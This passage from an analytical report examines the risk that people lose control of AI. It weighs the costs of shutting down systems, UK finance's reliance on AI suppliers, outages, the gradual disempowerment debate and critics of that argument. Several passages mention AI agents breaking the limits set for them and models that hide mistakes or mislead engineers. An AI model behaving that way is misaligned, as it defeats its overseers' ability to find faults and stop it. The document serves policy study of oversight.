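Often a company makes the decision, and it pays most of the cost of an interruption while much of the harm falls on others. The table shows the thresholds for a government that counts the full €100 billion of harm and for an operator that pays the whole cost of interruption but would bear only a tenth of the harm.

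| Cost of interruption | Government stops above | Operator stops above |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 1% | 10% |
| €5 billion | 5% | 50% |
| €20 billion | 20% | Never |

In the last row, the operator would lose €10 billion if the harm were certain, but it would pay €20 billion to prevent it. A purely self-interested operator would therefore leave the system running even if it knew the harm would happen.

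Dependence gives officials a reason to delay stopping a system, and delay can also raise the threshold for stopping it. If the fault has already spread and stopping would prevent only half the harm, the government's thresholds double, to 2 per cent for the cheap interruption and 40 per cent for the expensive one.

The formula gives too little weight to harm from which a country could not recover, because it treats a small chance of ruin like any other average loss. It can also overstate what would be lost by acting, since officials may be able to remove one of an agent's tools or block one use without shutting down the whole system.

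Low thresholds are also hard to maintain. Officials who always stop a system when the risk of disaster is exactly 1 per cent will interrupt it about 100 times for each disaster they prevent. If each interruption costs €1 billion, the policy only breaks even, and the officials will have been publicly wrong 99 times. They may become reluctant to stop the system even when the expected benefit still exceeds the cost.

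### How much UK finance relies on AI and its suppliers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 per cent use AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The ten firms with the most AI systems account for 62 per cent of the systems rated highly important.

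The rise may partly reflect changes in the survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions differed from 2024, and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. The results describe those firms rather than the whole sector.

Although 80 per cent of the firms have deployed AI agents, only 2 per cent have given them broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 per cent expect agents to carry out trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. In most of these firms, people could probably still make the important decisions if an agent were switched off.

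The firms look more vulnerable through their suppliers. Outside companies provide 53 per cent of the systems that the firms rate as highly important. The three largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power, account for 79 per cent of reported cloud relationships, and the three largest suppliers of access to models account for 54 per cent of reported relationships for model access. These percentages don't measure how much work passes through each relationship. But the firms described many of their cloud providers as both critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested their plans for leaving one. A firm cannot know its own C if it has never tried to leave, because it does not know how long leaving would take.

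Many would also struggle to estimate p. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on assurances from suppliers.

### Hours without a cloud provider

Shortly after 7am on 20 October 2026, a power problem disrupted one of Google Cloud's three London zones. The outage lasted about eight hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. For several hours, customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money. Some customers of Lloyds and HSBC could not log in, and the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales stopped working.

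Three weeks later, Microsoft's email and other office services failed for more than 12 hours. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that British police forces could not receive crime reports online and that pharmacists warned of delayed prescriptions. Some trading firms reported delays, and the outage halted a European bond repurchase. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million. At that rate, insured losses alone would have passed $1 billion within a day or two.

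Neither outage was caused by an AI model failing or by anyone choosing to switch a system off. Officials who deliberately stop a suspect system can sometimes warn users and shut it down in stages, which reduces the disruption. The outages are better evidence of how far disruption spreads from one supplier and how little warning the affected organisations may have. Both ended before anyone had to rebuild a process or use up reserves, so they reveal little about the effects of losing a service for a month.

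### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government deliberately caused a much longer interruption with an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that stayed in force for 18 days. Anthropic had only 90 minutes to comply, according to *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, published by the Russian technology site The Geek. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans as well as foreigners because it could not reliably check every user's nationality.

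Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of a narrow flaw, as quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026). That figure describes the model's reach, not how much anyone depended on it. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and hardly any organisation could have dismissed staff or rebuilt a service around it so quickly. Users could also turn to older models. The government therefore acted when C was about as low as it would ever be for a model of that size, so the episode provides little evidence of whether it would dare to do the same after three years of use.

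The disruption continued after access returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks suspicious requests and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a testing group, BridgeMind, found that the restored model's score for debugging software had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, apparently because the filter intervened in harmless tasks. Nobody has independently verified those results. But a business that gets a changed model back has to test it again before relying on it, which takes time and money.

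The order set off a debate outside the United States about sovereignty, according to Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*. The order was the first time Washington had applied export controls to an AI model itself rather than to hardware such as chips. Most foreign customers still could not use Mythos 5 after June, because Anthropic restored it only to vetted organisations in the United States.

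### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American customers can also lose access because of a political dispute. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described how the US Department of Defense fell out with Anthropic in early 2026. A contract signed in 2024 let the department use Anthropic's Claude models for classified work, including intelligence and combat operations, but restricted their use for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human involvement. The department later found the contract's restrictions too onerous, and Anthropic refused to drop these two.

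The department dropped Anthropic as a contractor and then designated Claude a supply-chain risk. Mounk noted that the United States usually reserves this label for companies such as Huawei, which he said the Chinese state effectively controls. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude, but when Ball spoke, they did not yet know whether the ban covered all their work or only their work for the department. A contractor that used Claude for its accounts might have to replace it even if it had never caused problems.

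The dispute shows that dependence gives both sides leverage. A company whose model a military needs can limit how the military uses it, and a government can threaten a company that needs contracts from the government and its suppliers. Neither kind of leverage depends much on whether the model is safe. A government that relies heavily on one supplier may hesitate to restrict a dangerous model, and a government willing to cut off a supplier may do so for reasons other than danger.

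### When switching off spreads the damage

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that advances in AI were making cyberattacks and operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability. It referred to recent difficulties in controlling AI agents and the growing number of connections between firms that use the same technologies and providers. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that the Bank cited the Google and Microsoft outages as a reason for financial firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software.

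An interruption at a shared supplier does more harm than separate interruptions at the same firms would. If one bank loses its payment system for a day, other banks can lend to it and serve some of its customers, but if ten banks lose the same system at once, there may be nobody left to help. In a Bank of England speech, Liz Oakes described how an outage can become a shortage of cash. A firm that cannot make payments may miss a margin call, a demand for more collateral to cover a possible loss. Its counterparties then lose confidence and withdraw money, leaving the firm weaker if there is another shock.

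Deliberately switching a system off could start the same sequence. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of the expert group, which advises the Bank, asked whether using a kill switch might unintentionally disrupt critical functions. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that in August the head of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, told firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through shared technology.

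Leaving the systems on may also be dangerous. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Bank's concern that agents at different firms might react alike to the same information and amplify market swings. Regulators could then face a bad choice between letting the agents all keep selling and halting them, which would remove many buyers and sellers at once. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examine how features of AI, including uniform models, concentrated suppliers and excessive trust, could amplify older weaknesses in finance, such as the lack of substitutes for an important service.

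Even people who never use AI may lose money if a government restricts it. Large cloud companies now have more than $4 trillion of AI-related financial exposure, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). The Bank warns that these companies' financing could come under strain if investors expected less revenue from AI. A ban on a leading model might lower those expectations. The $4 trillion figure doesn't measure what a ban would cost, but it gives finance ministers a reason to object to one.

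The Bank also found that Britain's financial system had been resilient so far, and the outages of October and November did not cause a financial crisis.

### Skills that fade while the system works

C may rise year after year even in an organisation that keeps all its staff. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

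People are bad at the first task because even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. The second task requires skills that fade from lack of practice during years of automation. It also arises mainly when something has gone wrong, when the operator needs more skill than usual.

Bainbridge noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant often do it well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely practise taking over from them. This spending is hard to justify to a finance director, since a system that never fails seems to need no trained staff.

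AI agents will probably leave more people stepping in mostly for exceptions. Sarah Breeden, then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in June 2026 that relying on a person to approve everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

A study of Polish doctors is among the best-known evidence that AI can have this effect. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) covered four centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the patient's bowel with a camera. The centres still did some examinations without it, and the researchers compared these with examinations from the three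 months before the AI was introduced.

The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The doctors found one in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done without it in the three months afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

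The study does not prove that the AI caused the decline, because the researchers did not randomly assign which doctors would be exposed to it. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. With the AI, doctors found adenomas in about 25 per cent of examinations, still below the earlier rate without it, which suggests that patients or working conditions had also changed. Three months is too short to show whether the skill would come back with practice, and results from experts are weak evidence about trainees who learn with AI from the start.

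Still, the study rightly measures how well people do the job when the system is off. Most evaluations of medical AI measure only their performance with its help. A hospital that does the same can record improving performance for years while its ability to manage without the AI declines.

### Society already depends on electricity

Rich societies could hardly function for a week without electricity, yet few people think they were wrong to adopt it, which suggests that dependence is not dangerous in itself. A society can depend safely on something if the supply is reliable, engineers understand how it fails, and essential services such as hospitals have backups. Where the only worry is an interruption in service, AI suppliers could meet much the same conditions.

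The comparison with electricity is less reassuring when people need to stop an AI system because it may be doing harm, for example by misleading its engineers. Nobody has to cut off all electricity for that reason. Shutting down one suspect source of electricity is a closer comparison. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan took its remaining nuclear reactors out of service one after another, and by May 2012 none was running. Reactors had supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. Japan managed without them because it already had power stations that burned gas, coal and oil, and because any power station can feed the same grid.

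Japan depended on electricity but could do without any particular source of it. The objection therefore holds for AI only where several independent systems can do the same job.

### Changing to another supplier

Many companies can switch AI models in a few days, particularly if they use them to draft text or write code. The supply of models is also less concentrated than the supply of cloud computing, at least in British finance. The technology trade association techUK argues that sovereignty rests on control and choice, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. On that view, a firm that buys from abroad but can change supplier may be better placed than one tied to a weak supplier at home.

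Switching to a second supplier works if it is independent of the first. Suppose each of two suppliers fails on one day in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down on only one day in 10,000. But if half of each supplier's failures come from a cloud they share, both will be down on at least one day in 200, which is 50 times as often. Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, told ITPro that he would want to know how many banks had checked whether their backup supplier used the same Google infrastructure as their main one. AI developers share infrastructure with their customers too. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI among the organisations affected by the Microsoft outage.

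Spare capacity also matters. If three suppliers each serve a third of the market and one stops, the other two must each take on 50 per cent more work immediately. They may not have the computing power to do so, and they will probably serve their existing customers first.

Switching to another supplier's model is a good answer to a bankruptcy, a local power cut or a quarrel with one company, but a much weaker one to a flaw that all the leading models share. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, made by two of its competitors, could find the same software weaknesses as Fable 5. If several developers train their models in similar ways and the models learn to hide their mistakes, changing supplier will restore the service without removing the danger.

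### The cost of refusing useful systems

Precautionary shutdowns can also cause deaths. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects of Japan closing its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident. Imported fuel made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. Japan had a substitute for nuclear power and could afford it, but the shutdown still caused harm.

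Going without an AI system that catches tumours, fraud or failing machinery can likewise do great harm, so the objection is right to count the benefits people lose when they refuse a system or stop it too readily. It is a weaker argument for letting the alternatives disappear. In the earlier example, the hospital can read 130 scans a day with the AI and still keep enough radiologists to read 100 without it. The hospital saves less money this way but still reads all the extra scans. Whether keeping the radiologists is worth the money depends on how likely the hospital is to need them.

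Some organizations that adopt AI have no human expertise to preserve as a backup. A rural clinic that has never had a radiologist loses no skill by adopting AI, and if the system fails, its patients are back where they were. Requiring the clinic to have a radiologist on standby would only deny them the scans. But if the government then cancels a plan to train radiologists for the region because the AI seems good enough, the region loses a backup it would otherwise have had.

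## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

A hospital that keeps enough radiologists can switch off a faulty AI system, but this protects patients only if its managers also have a reason to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems take over these roles, people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any system seizing power.

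### The participation argument

People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose where to shop. They also influence them because institutions cannot work without people. An army needs soldiers who will obey, and a film studio needs people who will buy tickets. Kulveit and colleagues think this need does much to keep institutions useful to people, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

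Suppose a government spends €1 billion on schools, which eventually adds €5 billion to what workers produce. With taxes at 30 per cent, the treasury gets back €1.5 billion, so even a ruler who didn't care about children would pay for schools. If AI does most of the work and the same schools add only €2 billion, the treasury gets back €600 million. The schools now lose the government money, so their funding depends on the ruler's goodwill or on voters.

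The argument also assumes that AI systems will become able to do most of what people contribute, at lower cost. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only steady improvement, not a sudden leap in capability or AI systems that conspire against people. People can also be at a disadvantage before AI can do a whole job alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. An accountant who refuses to use AI might lose clients to one who uses it, years before any AI system could run the practice.

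Competition pushes institutions to replace people with AI. A company that pays people for work AI does more cheaply has higher costs than rivals that use AI, and an army that waits for human approval may react more slowly than an enemy that doesn't. Managers and ministers may dislike the change but accept it anyway, because institutions that resist lose business or wars to those that adopt AI.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that institutions may drift away from what people want even if no AI system rebels. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks although they may live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure their basic needs. The first can turn into the second. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income today, 100 units, and later receive 200 out of 2,000. They have twice as much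 money, but whoever directs the other 1,800 can outbid them for land and electricity. If those prices more than double, people can afford less land and electricity than before.

People often delegate decisions and can usually take them back, so letting AI make decisions is not in itself disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. This could happen even if people were numerous and prosperous.

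### How economy, state and culture reinforce one another

People who lose influence in one area can often use their influence in another to get it back. If wages fall, for example, they can vote for higher taxes on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues think such corrections may fail because losses in one area also weaken people in the others.

| Area | What gives people influence now | How AI could weaken it | Effect on the other areas |
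|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Employers need their work | AI does the work and makes more of the business decisions | Companies that gain from replacing people can spend more on lobbying and advertising |
| State | It needs their taxes, service and votes | AI profits fund the state, and AI systems do officials' work | Governments have less reason to protect jobs or free debate |
| Culture | People make and choose what others read and watch | AI produces most of it | People may come to favour handing more power to AI |

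The paper's main concern is that people will come to believe they should give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. People who believed this would use their remaining votes and money to speed up their own loss of influence.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson criticised the argument in his essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asking why three areas that start out reasonably healthy should not keep one another healthy. For example, people with money can pay for honest news, which helps them elect governments that protect their money. The paper's authors replied that the feedback could easily go the other way. That is true, but it makes disempowerment possible rather than expected, and nobody has measured which direction is stronger.

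In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition it would provoke. People respond to expectations as well as events, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their savings. Fear of disempowerment could therefore lead to strikes, new political parties or bans long before AI has displaced most workers.

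This is a serious gap in the argument, although resistance depends on leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so workers have more power early on than they would after AI had learned their jobs. Jedlička does not promise a happy outcome either, since he expects the conflict itself to be a major source of disruption.

### Governments that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, one that gets most of its income from a natural resource such as oil. The rulers of a rentier state need little tax from citizens, so they have less reason to give citizens a say.

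*Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, uses the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs, subsidies and services. These two countries fit the narrower claim that a government can treat its people generously and still refuse them power if it does not depend on their taxes.

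Even that claim does not fit Norway, which has earned vast sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had a strong parliament and independent courts before it found oil. Today's democracies are in a similar position with AI, so the comparison with oil states gives them more reason for hope than the oil monarchies alone would suggest.

In another respect, the comparison understates the danger. Oil states still need people to run the wells, staff the ministries and police the streets. In 1978, striking oil workers cut off much of the Shah of Iran's revenue and helped bring him down. A government whose AI systems did all this work would not have to fear such a strike.

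The token tax illustrates the problem. It could fund support for people who lose their jobs, but a government funded mainly by the tax would depend on AI companies rather than workers for its revenue, much as an oil state depends on oil. *Position* urges governments to pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. Its effect would then depend largely on whether citizens had a firm right to the money or needed each new government to grant it.

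### Votes, property and law

People also have power that does not come from their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a legal form that could let AI agents accumulate resources, responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could also tax AI and give the money to people who lost their jobs to it.

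Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep political influence without working. Most have stopped working, yet governments in rich democracies hesitate to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. But workers also have reasons to protect pensions, since they expect to retire one day and have parents of their own. Nobody knows how well voters would fare in a country where hardly anyone worked.

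Kulveit replied to Davidson that formal power may stop giving people real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has any real say over what it collects or how the money is spent. Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that once came with it, but it doesn't show that people would lose their own power without resisting.

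Davidson also argues that people will keep economic power through property. Even if AI does all the work, people will own the companies and machines, and AI advisers can invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages.

The paper's authors replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more money, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot. They also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Even where the law lets everyone buy shares, that right is of little use to people without savings. Davidson himself expects only a small fraction of people to own much of the capital.

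Legal rights have a similar weakness. A court can order a government to pay a benefit or release a prisoner, but officials and police have to carry out the order. Some will also refuse a ruler's unlawful command. If AI systems replaced these people, legal rights would depend on whose orders the systems followed.

### Whether aligned AI would strengthen citizens

AI might also give people more influence than they have now. A citizen with a capable and honest AI adviser could understand a tax bill, challenge a planning decision or notice that a politician was misleading her. Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to AI systems could be a grave mistake if those systems are more competent than people and really act in people's interests.

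Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, accepts that giving everyone a personal AI representative would help a little, but argues that states and companies would have AI systems too and could coordinate them better than millions of separate citizens. Even with better tools, individuals might therefore lose influence relative to these organisations. Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

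Suppose a new rule would earn one company €100 million and cost ten million people €20 each. The public would lose €200 million, but few people will spend a day fighting over €20. AI representatives could make it easier to fight the rule by finding everyone affected and collecting €1 from each, which would raise €10 million for a campaign. Kulveit may therefore underestimate how much AI would help scattered groups to organise. That would depend on whether politicians had to listen to the campaign, and whether the companies supplying the representatives let them work against those companies' interests.

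### Concentrated power and lost human control

If a few people own or command the AI systems, most people could lose their influence even though humans remain in charge. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to who holds it. In this case, citizens could lose control while humanity as a whole keeps it.

| Who can change what an institution does | Have most people lost control of it? | Has humanity lost control of it? |
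|---|---|---|
| Citizens, through officials who can overrule AI systems | No | No |
| A few owners or rulers who command the AI systems | Yes | No |
| Nobody, because no one can redirect the AI systems that run it | Yes | Yes |

Davidson thinks the argument mostly leads to concentrated power. He sees how competition could take influence away from ordinary people, but not how it would disempower the leaders of the United States and China or the heads of the main AI companies. They are few enough to negotiate with one another, and they would have strong reasons to keep their power. If alignment were solved, truthful AI advisers could also warn them in time. He roughly estimates that everyone being disempowered even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

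The authors replied that even powerful people often serve the institutions they lead. An AI system that worked for the American state as a whole would follow the state's interests, and the president might end up merely approving its output. If it obeyed the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist. A leader might also knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals might then have to make similar bargains to keep up.

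Davidson's argument is more convincing for the next few decades, because the route to rule by a few people requires fewer assumptions. People can also see it happening, since the owners can be identified. But most citizens would lose their influence either way. For them, the main difference is that people can overthrow or outlive a dictator, although a dictator whose police were AI systems might be very hard to overthrow.

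### AI in the British government

Britain's government adopted AI early and enthusiastically. In November 2024, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the cabinet of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, that AI could take over much of the civil service's administrative work. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reports that ministers struggling with tight budgets saw this as a solution. His article for the New Statesman draws on dozens of interviews, mostly with anonymous sources, so much of it is hard for outsiders to check.

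Dunn describes AI at several stages of government work:

- *Drafting.* Text that a language model composed has made its way into an act of Parliament.
- *Advice.* Language models summarise briefings for ministers, draft officials' emails and compose speeches for the House of Commons.
- *Decisions on spending.* AI analysed the bids for money that departments submitted for the June 2025 Spending Review, the foundation of the government's financial plans.

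None of this shows that AI took a decision away from anyone. Members of Parliament still had to pass the act, and Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, presented the Spending Review. Using AI to draft laws need not be harmful either. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI regularly suggest changes to its laws and speed up legislation by up to 70 per cent, and *AI-Generated Law* (2025) argues that the idea is not new and not necessarily terrible. A clause that a language model wrote and three lawyers checked may be better than one a tired official wrote alone.

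The Spending Review is the more important case, because it decided how much money went to schools, hospitals and housing, and it also gave £2 billion to AI. An adviser who had pushed for AI told Dunn they felt reasonably confident of a good outcome, which suggests the money came from successful lobbying by people rather than from software favouring itself. Dunn worries mainly that Britain is handing influence to the foreign companies that build the models and the people who own them. If he is right, his evidence points more to concentrated human power than to a loss of human control.

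AI is also changing how Parliament questions the government. The Spectator Australia's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports that the number of written questions from members of both houses doubled in 2025, which Commons clerks blamed on AI. Questions to the Home Office rose by 92 per cent. Parliament has since introduced an AI tool to restrain members who rely on AI too heavily. A department that receives twice as many questions with the same staff can spend only half as long on each. If it also used AI to write the answers, a member and a minister could complete an exchange without either of them thinking about it.

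### When an official's approval stops being a decision

Ministers have always signed papers they did not write and could not fully check, so relying on someone else's work does not by itself make approval a formality. But the civil servants who wrote those papers could object, resign or answer questions from a parliamentary committee. A minister who replaces them with an AI system loses these checks unless somebody else provides them.

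An approval is a real decision if the official would have refused a bad recommendation. To do so, she needs enough time and information to recognise a bad recommendation, an alternative to choose, and the freedom to refuse without being punished. An official who must approve 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to check a name and an amount but not to judge a disputed disability claim. *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar distinction for people who use chatbots. Deferring to a chatbot disempowers them if, for example, it distorts their view of reality, but deference alone does not.

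How often officials overrule an AI system is not enough to show whether they review its recommendations carefully. Suppose the system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and an official rejects 50. If she reads carefully, all 50 may be errors. If she picks them at random to look diligent, an average of only 0.5 will be errors. The rejection rate is 0.5% in both cases. An auditor could tell the difference by adding recommendations known to be wrong, without telling her, and counting how many she rejects.

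Even a careful official may see a file only after software has made the important choice. If an AI system reduces 40 budget bids to a one-page ranking, a minister who reads only that page can't rescue a good proposal that the system misunderstood. To keep control of the decision, the minister needs people who have read the original bids and can explain what the summary left out.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might become permanent. In its account, each time an institution bypasses human judgement, its staff become less able to exercise it. Eventually, people still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise and standing to challenge AI systems' decisions. Its scenario is set in about 2049, so this is a hypothesis about a state far more automated than Britain's.

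Early signs that people are losing influence over institutions might already be visible from outside. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which are often public. A ministry that bought more AI every year while cutting the posts of people who could question the AI's output would leave evidence in these records, even if a named official still signed every decision.

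## The combined argument, its critics and the choice of when to act

A ministry that buys more AI every year and cuts staff who could question it may have a sensible reason for each decision, such as better models, a supplier's discount or a tight budget. The case for treating loss of control as a policy problem is that rapid progress, opacity, commercial pressure and dependence push many organisations towards such decisions at the same time.

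### Seven premises

Written out in full, the argument mixes observations, predictions and a judgement about what is worth paying for:

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI agents sometimes break the limits people set for them, and nobody can yet reliably prevent it | Empirical |
| Capabilities will keep improving faster than tests, safeguards and laws | Forecast from measured trends |
| Overseers cannot see enough of models and companies to find serious faults in time | Empirical for today's models, a forecast for later ones |
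| Developers will use and release systems they cannot adequately control, because other people bear much of the risk | Forecast from incentives and past conduct |
| Institutions will depend on these systems so heavily that they hesitate to stop them | Forecast |
| At least one system will then do harm that people cannot halt or reverse at a bearable cost | Forecast |
| Making that outcome less likely is worth a definite cost today | Value judgement |

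The evidence is strongest for the claim that agents break their limits, which two developers and a government institute have documented in their own tests. It is weakest for the claim about irreversible harm, because no such harm has occurred. No evidence can settle the value judgement. Someone may accept every forecast and still think that restricting what people can build is too great a sacrifice, while someone who doubts the forecasts may accept restrictions as a precaution, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

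The four conditions also make one another worse. Suppose a developer plans to test a new model for eight weeks, then learns that a rival will release one in five weeks. It cuts its testing to five weeks. Because it does not publish how long it tested, customers cannot tell its model from one tested more carefully, so a more careful company gains nothing from the extra testing. The developer lowers its prices to win customers, and within months thousands of businesses have built the model into their work. A fault that testing would have revealed in the seventh week, when fixing it would have meant only a short delay, is discovered a year later, when removing the model would bring those businesses to a halt. Meanwhile, their payments have funded faster development, and the next model gets four weeks of testing.

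Other effects work in the opposite direction. A public incident can frighten customers and lead a developer to pause, as happened at OpenAI. Nobody has measured which effects are stronger, so the interactions justify concern but do not show that control must keep weakening.

### Required steps and separate routes

Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing while making it less probable. If five independent steps must all happen, and each has a probability of 80 per cent, the probability that all five happen is:

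0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A person who considers every step likely should therefore consider the whole scenario unlikely. But the steps may not be independent. If the first step makes the remaining four more likely, so that each then has a probability of 95 per cent, the whole scenario has a probability of about 65 per cent.

An outcome is more likely when several routes can lead to it. If three independent routes each have a 33 per cent chance of leading to the outcome, the chance that at least one does is about 70 per cent. The combined chance is lower if the routes share a cause. If all three depend on the same breakthrough and always succeed or fail together, it is 33 per cent.

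Control over AI can be lost by separate routes, each with its own requirements. An AI system can undermine control only if it has the capability, tendency and opportunity to do so, but nobody needs to depend on it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. People can also surrender control gradually, which requires dependence on AI but not misalignment. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of all the premises in the table will therefore underestimate the risk, and a supporter who counts every frightening scenario as an independent route will overestimate it.

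### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most thorough alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take that long to rebuild their work around a new technology. They still expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution.

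Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing, but they dispute that growing capability must bring growing power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power, which people can do by giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Many researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that such limits would hold, so they concentrate on giving AI systems the right goals.

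Critics also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its makers would redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

On commercial races, the essay notes that steamboat owners, meatpackers and early airlines also neglected safety until regulation held them accountable. Among self-driving car companies, the careful Waymo took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently, partly because the harm from a recommendation algorithm is harder to trace to its cause than a car crash. Loss of control could resemble either case, because a conspicuous break-in leaves evidence but corrupted research or a gradual handover of judgement to AI may not.

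Narayanan defended the framework in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* His team had compared models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose dramatically while their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and failing safely, improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concluded that for now an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision and doing high-stakes work. This limit would slow the growth of dependence, and it fits the caution of British financial firms, hardly any of which give agents broad autonomy. But he expects the framework to hold "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement.

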